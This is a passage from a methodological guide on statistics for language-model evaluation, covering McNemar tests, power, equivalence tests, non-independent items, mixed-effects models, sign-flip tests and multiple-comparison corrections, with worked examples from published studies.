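SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much the items differ from one another. For example, Pistotti and colleagues report a mean of −2.61 bits and t = −5.95 over 33 items for sentences with both gaps in their parasitic-gap experiment. The mean is negative because they subtract the surprisal of the wrong sentence from that of the right one. With the subtraction reversed, the surprisal difference is +2.61 bits.

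From these numbers, we can calculate a standard error of 2.61 / 5.95 = 0.44 bits and a standard deviation of 0.44 × √33, or about 2.5 bits. For 33 items, the 95% interval extends 2.04 standard errors each way, from −3.5 to −1.7 bits on their scale. The effect is clearly different from zero, but the largest effect in the interval is about twice the smallest. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 85% of items would show the predicted sign, so several items could still go the wrong way.

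The same experiment shows how much a crossed design can reduce noise. The direct preference measure, which compares two different critical words after "who", had a mean of 2.17 bits and t = 1.49, so its standard deviation was about 8.4 bits. Most of that spread exists because the critical words differ in predictability for reasons unrelated to the filler. The difference in differences had a mean of 5.17 bits and t = 7.11, so its standard deviation was 4.2 bits, which means that subtracting the baseline halved the spread between items. The p-value of 0.072 that Pistotti and colleagues give for direct preference is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.15.

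A few extreme items can lower the t statistic even when they favor the predicted effect. Suppose five items have differences of −0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, which gives t = 2.4. If the last value were 30 instead of 4, the evidence for a positive effect should not weaken, but t falls to 1.2 because the standard deviation grows faster than the mean. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test avoids this by ranking the differences by absolute size and comparing the rank totals of the positive and negative ones. In both versions of the example, the totals are 14 for the positive differences and 1 for the negative.

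### Items that change under ablation

Accuracy with and without a cue is measured on the same items, so the two samples are not independent. McNemar's test uses only the items whose result changes. An ablation breaks an item if the model goes from right to wrong, and repairs it if the model goes from wrong to right. If the ablation has no systematic effect, a changed item is equally likely to be broken or repaired, so the number of broken items among those that changed again follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2.

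On the 50 conditionals marked only by the face or body, the number correct rose from 34 to 38 when only the hands stayed visible. If the ablation broke 4 items and repaired 8, the probability of 4 or fewer heads in 12 fair coin tosses is 0.194, which gives a two-sided exact p-value of about 0.39. The same net gain could also come from 0 broken and 4 repaired (p = 0.125) or from 12 broken and 16 repaired (p = 0.57). Because the test can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone, a paper should report how many items were broken and how many were repaired.

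Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compare versions of the test and find the exact one too conservative, so it misses real effects more often than necessary. They recommend a mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the example, it lowers the p-value from 0.39 to 0.27. A simpler approximation is enough when many items change. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses it when at least 20 items change and the mid-p test when fewer do.

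In their sign language study, Karabüklü and colleagues describe a two-tailed exact binomial test against the accuracy with the full video, with a Bonferroni correction, but they do not mention pairing or give the number of tests in the correction. The test could be McNemar's test, which is a binomial test on the items whose correctness changed. It could also be an unpaired test of whether the accuracy after ablation differs from the full-video accuracy, treated as a fixed number.

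The reported results fit the unpaired version of the test poorly. With only the hands visible, accuracy on classifiers fell from 63% to 53%. The text describes this drop as significant, but an unpaired binomial test gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02, which is above the threshold even if the correction covers only the eight ablations (0.05 / 8 = 0.00625). The text also describes as significant the drops from 65% to 53% on positive sentences with only the hands visible and from 75% to 64% on wh-questions in the worst condition without the hands, but both have unpaired p-values of about 0.01.

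A paired test could explain these verdicts. The drop on classifiers is a net loss of about 15 videos. If the ablation made the model fail on 21 videos it had got right and succeed on 6 it had got wrong, McNemar's test gives p = 0.0059, just under the corrected threshold for eight tests. With the same net loss and fewer new successes, the p-value would be lower. A less strict correction for multiple tests would also explain the verdicts, as would the study's separate test on the size of the surprisal difference, if the text refers to that one. The published description is not detailed enough to tell which explanation is right.

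The choice matters because the unpaired test can err in either direction. For classifiers, it assumes that the number of correct answers varies by about 5.9 from sample to sample. McNemar's test, which is paired, instead uses the square root of the number of videos that change. It is therefore more sensitive than the unpaired test if fewer than about 35 of the 150 videos change, and less sensitive if more do.

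### Changes in size

A paired t-test can detect a shift in the surprisal differences even when accuracy stays the same. For each item, the researcher subtracts the surprisal difference without the cue from the difference with the cue, then runs a one-sample t-test on these changes. This gives the average change in bits, with a confidence interval.

Pairing helps because some items are easy under both conditions and others are hard under both. If the scores under the two conditions have equal variance and correlation r, the variance of their average difference is 1 − r times what it would be for two separate sets of items. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance, so an unpaired design would need twice as many items per condition for the same precision. (Miller gives the reduction at a correlation of 0.5 as a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

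### Comparing two drops

Researchers often support the claim that an ablation is selective by reporting that one drop in accuracy is significant and another is not. This does not test the claim, because each p-value comes from comparing one drop with zero, while the claim is about the difference between the two drops.

Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy on one phenomenon by 12 points and on another by 8, each with a standard error of 5 points. The first drop is significant (p = 0.016) and the second is not (p = 0.11). But the difference between the two drops is 4 points, with a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so p is 0.57. There is almost no evidence that the ablation affected the two phenomena differently.

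In the sign language study, covering the hands lowered accuracy by 29 points on fingerspelling and by 8 points on conditionals marked only by the face or body. Karabüklü and colleagues compare each condition with the full video but do not compare the two drops with each other. A rough calculation that ignores pairing gives a difference of 21 points between the drops, with a standard error of about 11 (p = 0.05). The 95% interval for the drop on the conditionals runs from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 27, which is nearly as large as the loss on fingerspelling. Pairing would probably narrow the interval, so covering the hands probably hurt fingerspelling more, but the evidence is weaker than one significant and one non-significant result would suggest.

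Statisticians call such a difference in differences an interaction. When the phenomena have different items, the simplest test is a two-sample t-test comparing the per-item changes in bits between the two phenomena. Accuracy is a poor scale for this test, since an ablation can look selective only because accuracy on one phenomenon started near 0% and had little room to fall. Surprisal differences avoid this problem because they have no floor or ceiling.

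### Power and missing effects

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. With 50 items, McNemar's test has little power. The p-value is lowest when all the changed items change in the same direction, and it is then 2 × (1/2)ᵏ for k changed items. Five changed items give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so an accuracy drop smaller than 12 points cannot be significant at the 0.05 level.

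Correcting for multiple tests reduces power further. The sign language study has 88 comparisons (11 sets times eight ablations). The table assumes 50 items and an ablation that turns some correct items incorrect but never the reverse. Its last column gives the true drop needed for the test to be significant at least 80% of the time, the usual target for power.

| Tests in the correction | Threshold for p | Fewest changed items | Smallest significant drop | True drop for 80% power |
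|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 12 points | 16 points |
| 11 | 0.0045 | 9 | 18 points | 22 points |
| 88 | 0.00057 | 12 | 24 points | 29 points |

An ablation that also corrects some of the system's errors needs an even larger drop to reach significance. Karabüklü and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample of 50 conditionals could explain why the system seemed insensitive to every ablation.

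*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study across languages, warns that significant estimates from underpowered experiments also tend to exaggerate the effect. For example, if the true drop is 12 points on 50 items, a single uncorrected test is significant only when at least six items change. This happens 56% of the time, and the average drop in those cases is about 15 points. If researchers publish only the significant cases, readers will overestimate the effect by about a quarter.

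Researchers should calculate power before an experiment. Power calculated afterwards from the observed effect adds nothing to the p-value, so *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, instead reports the smallest effect that its experiment could have detected. In a surprisal experiment with 50 items, if the differences have a standard deviation of 2.5 bits, the standard error is 0.35 bits. The smallest average difference that a t-test would detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 times the standard error, or 1 bit.

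An equivalence test can therefore provide evidence that a model ignores a cue, which a non-significant drop does not show. The researcher decides in advance which effects would be too small to matter, for example those under 5 points, and then tests whether the data rule out larger ones. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against a drop of 5 points and one against a gain of 5 points. Both are significant at 0.05 exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

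Suppose masking a cue makes a model fail 2 of 50 items it had gotten right and pass 2 it had gotten wrong. Accuracy does not change, but the 90% interval for the difference is roughly −6.6 to +6.6 points, so we cannot rule out a drop of 6 points. With 500 items and 20 changes in each direction, the interval is about −2.1 to +2.1, and we can conclude that any effect on accuracy is smaller than 5 points. A stricter test would set the limit in bits of surprisal, since a cue can have a weak effect on surprisal without changing accuracy.

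### Items that are not independent

These tests all assume that items are independent. Pairs from the same template violate this assumption, because a shortcut that solves one of them often solves the rest.

The design effect measures the cost. For groups of m items whose results have a correlation of ρ within a group,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

and the effective number of items is the actual number divided by the design effect. With 1,000 pairs per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is about 101, so the 1,000 pairs are worth about 10 independent ones. In the code-editing study, which repeated each task 13 times, the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At the upper end, 13 repetitions carried barely more information than one.

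Miller measured the same problem on real tests, including DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while allowing for shared passages gave 1.34, about three times as much. An effect that looks secure under the first figure could easily be noise under the second. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a study of scoring rules for classifiers, reports differences that are significant when the researchers count 90 pairs of scores as independent, but not when they use the units that really are independent. Counting all 90 pairs overstates the effective sample size about tenfold.

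The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. To claim that a model handles one sentence type with a particular set of words, a researcher can treat each of the 1,000 pairs in a BLiMP set as an observation. A claim about subject-verb agreement in general needs several templates, and the number of templates limits its precision. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, trained models on 96 artificial languages and tested each model on 34 phenomena with 100 pairs apiece. Models averaged 94.1% on languages that put the verb between subject and object and mark the object, and 89.3% on languages with the same word order that instead mark the subject of a transitive verb. Each average covers more than 160,000 scored pairs, but only 16 languages with three models each. A test of whether one kind of language is easier to learn should therefore use the language as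 its unit of analysis.

Items can also share words. *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2022) compared the surprisal of two kinds of implausible word, one related to the expected word and one unrelated. In "Lydia cannot eat anymore as she is so half now", "half" is related to the expected word "full", while "mild" in the same position is not. All eight models assigned lower surprisal to the related words. Some words appeared in more than one sentence, so the researchers had to account for both shared sentences and shared words.

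### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model handles several kinds of overlap in one analysis. For an experiment that runs the same items through models with different seeds, with and without a cue, a simple version in the notation of the statistics program R is

difference ~ ablation + (1 | item) + (1 | seed)

The surprisal difference is on the left. "Ablation" is the fixed effect, the average change the researcher wants to estimate. The terms in brackets are random effects. The first gives each item its own baseline, since some sentences are easier than others, and the second does the same for each seed. The program estimates how much these baselines vary and uses this to calculate the uncertainty of the fixed effect. To test whether an ablation hurts performance on one phenomenon more than another, the researcher replaces "ablation" with "ablation * phenomenon", which adds the interaction.

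A mixed-effects model can lose the benefit of pairing if it omits a random effect for each test item. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 exam questions from 14 subjects. With a random effect for exam subject alone, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 points, about the same as for an unpaired test. Adding a random effect for each question lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 of a paired test.

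The simple formula also assumes that the ablation affects every item equally. If ten models are tested on the same 33 items, it treats the results as 330 independent measurements of the effect. The terms (1 + ablation | item) and (1 + ablation | seed) let the effect vary between items and seeds. These random slopes usually widen the interval, and they are the safer default. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) includes every random slope its design allows, but leaves out the correlations between them to help the estimation converge.

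Small datasets often can't support so many terms. The program then reports a singular fit, which usually means it has estimated the variation of some random effect as zero. For this reason, Michaelov and Bergen removed the random effect for the critical word from one of their analyses. Mandujano Reyes warns that a singular fit can silently turn the analysis into an ordinary regression that ignores the grouping.

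The function-word study by Yang and colleagues used the formula `acc ~ condition + (1 | category:phenomenon) + (1 | seed)`, with three seeds for each version of English. The seed effect covers only what runs with the same seed share across all versions. But each version needed its own training run, and one run can be slightly better or worse than another on every phenomenon. Adding `(1 | condition:seed)` would account for this. Without it, the analysis may treat the many phenomena from one run as independent evidence about the corpus, so the p-values below 0.05 are probably somewhat too small. This matters little for the 12-point loss from deleting function words, but could matter for the 3-point losses.

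### Seeds and the sign-flip test

More test items cannot substitute for more training runs. In the sign language study, the original system and the one trained without the face each come from a single run. A test on the 123 videos of wh-questions can therefore show that the two systems differ, but not that removing the face caused the difference. Testing the cause requires several runs of each kind, and the sample size is the number of runs.

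Dai and colleagues used five starting points. For each one, they calculated how much more the error on the test pairs rose after removing influential sentences than after removing random ones, and averaged this difference over the 15 phenomena.

They analysed these numbers with a sign-flip test. If it made no difference which sentences they removed, each number would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test counts how many of the 2⁵ = 32 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the five numbers give an average at least as high as the observed one. When all five numbers are positive, only the observed combination gives an average that high, so the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. With invented values of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the average is 0.2. Changing −0.1 to 0.1 gives a higher average, so two combinations count and p is 2/32, or 0.0625.

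The test does not assume a normal distribution, but its smallest possible p-value depends only on the number of seeds. With five seeds, the minimum is 1/32 for a one-sided test and 1/16 for a two-sided test, so the two-sided test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, however large the effect. With three seeds, even a one-sided test cannot go below 1/8. To test each of the 15 phenomena separately with a Bonferroni correction, Dai and colleagues would have needed at least nine seeds for a one-sided test to reach significance.

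A paired t-test can reach much smaller p-values with five seeds because it also uses the size and consistency of the differences. For "It's herself who Karen criticized", the extra accuracy drop averaged 44.4 points with a standard deviation of 5.7, so t is about 17 and p is below 0.0001. But the test assumes that the differences between runs follow a normal distribution, and five values are too few to check this.

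### Correcting for many tests

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons was significant in 19.2% of simulations without a correction and in 4.2% with the Bonferroni correction. These percentages estimate the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a group of tests.

The Holm correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second at most 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. That result and all those after it are not significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With m tests, it finds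 the largest p-value that is no higher than its rank × 0.05 / m, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

Here are the thresholds for five invented p-values:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
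| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The choice between Bonferroni and Holm can change which results are significant. Dai and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of the extra accuracy drop for each of their 15 phenomena. Paired t-tests on these figures give 12 significant results under Bonferroni, which uses a threshold of 0.0033. The other three phenomena have p-values of about 0.005, 0.007 and 0.009. Under Holm, all 15 are significant, because the 12 smaller p-values pass first and the last three are compared with thresholds of 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Since Holm gives the same protection against false positives, there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni, except that it is easier to calculate by hand.

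Controlling the false discovery rate suits a search through many phenomena for ones worth studying further, where a few false positives do little harm. Michaelov and Bergen controlled it across all their tests. A study that makes one or two firm claims about a cue should use Holm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, also assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, while Holm works for any pattern of dependence.

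A correction for multiple comparisons must count every test the researcher ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies its corrections to every comparison between models, because users might otherwise report only a convenient subset. The same risk exists in minimal-pair studies, where researchers can choose among several scores. A researcher who tries total surprisal, mean surprisal and SLOR on 11 phenomena has run 33 tests, even if the paper reports only the score with the highest accuracy.
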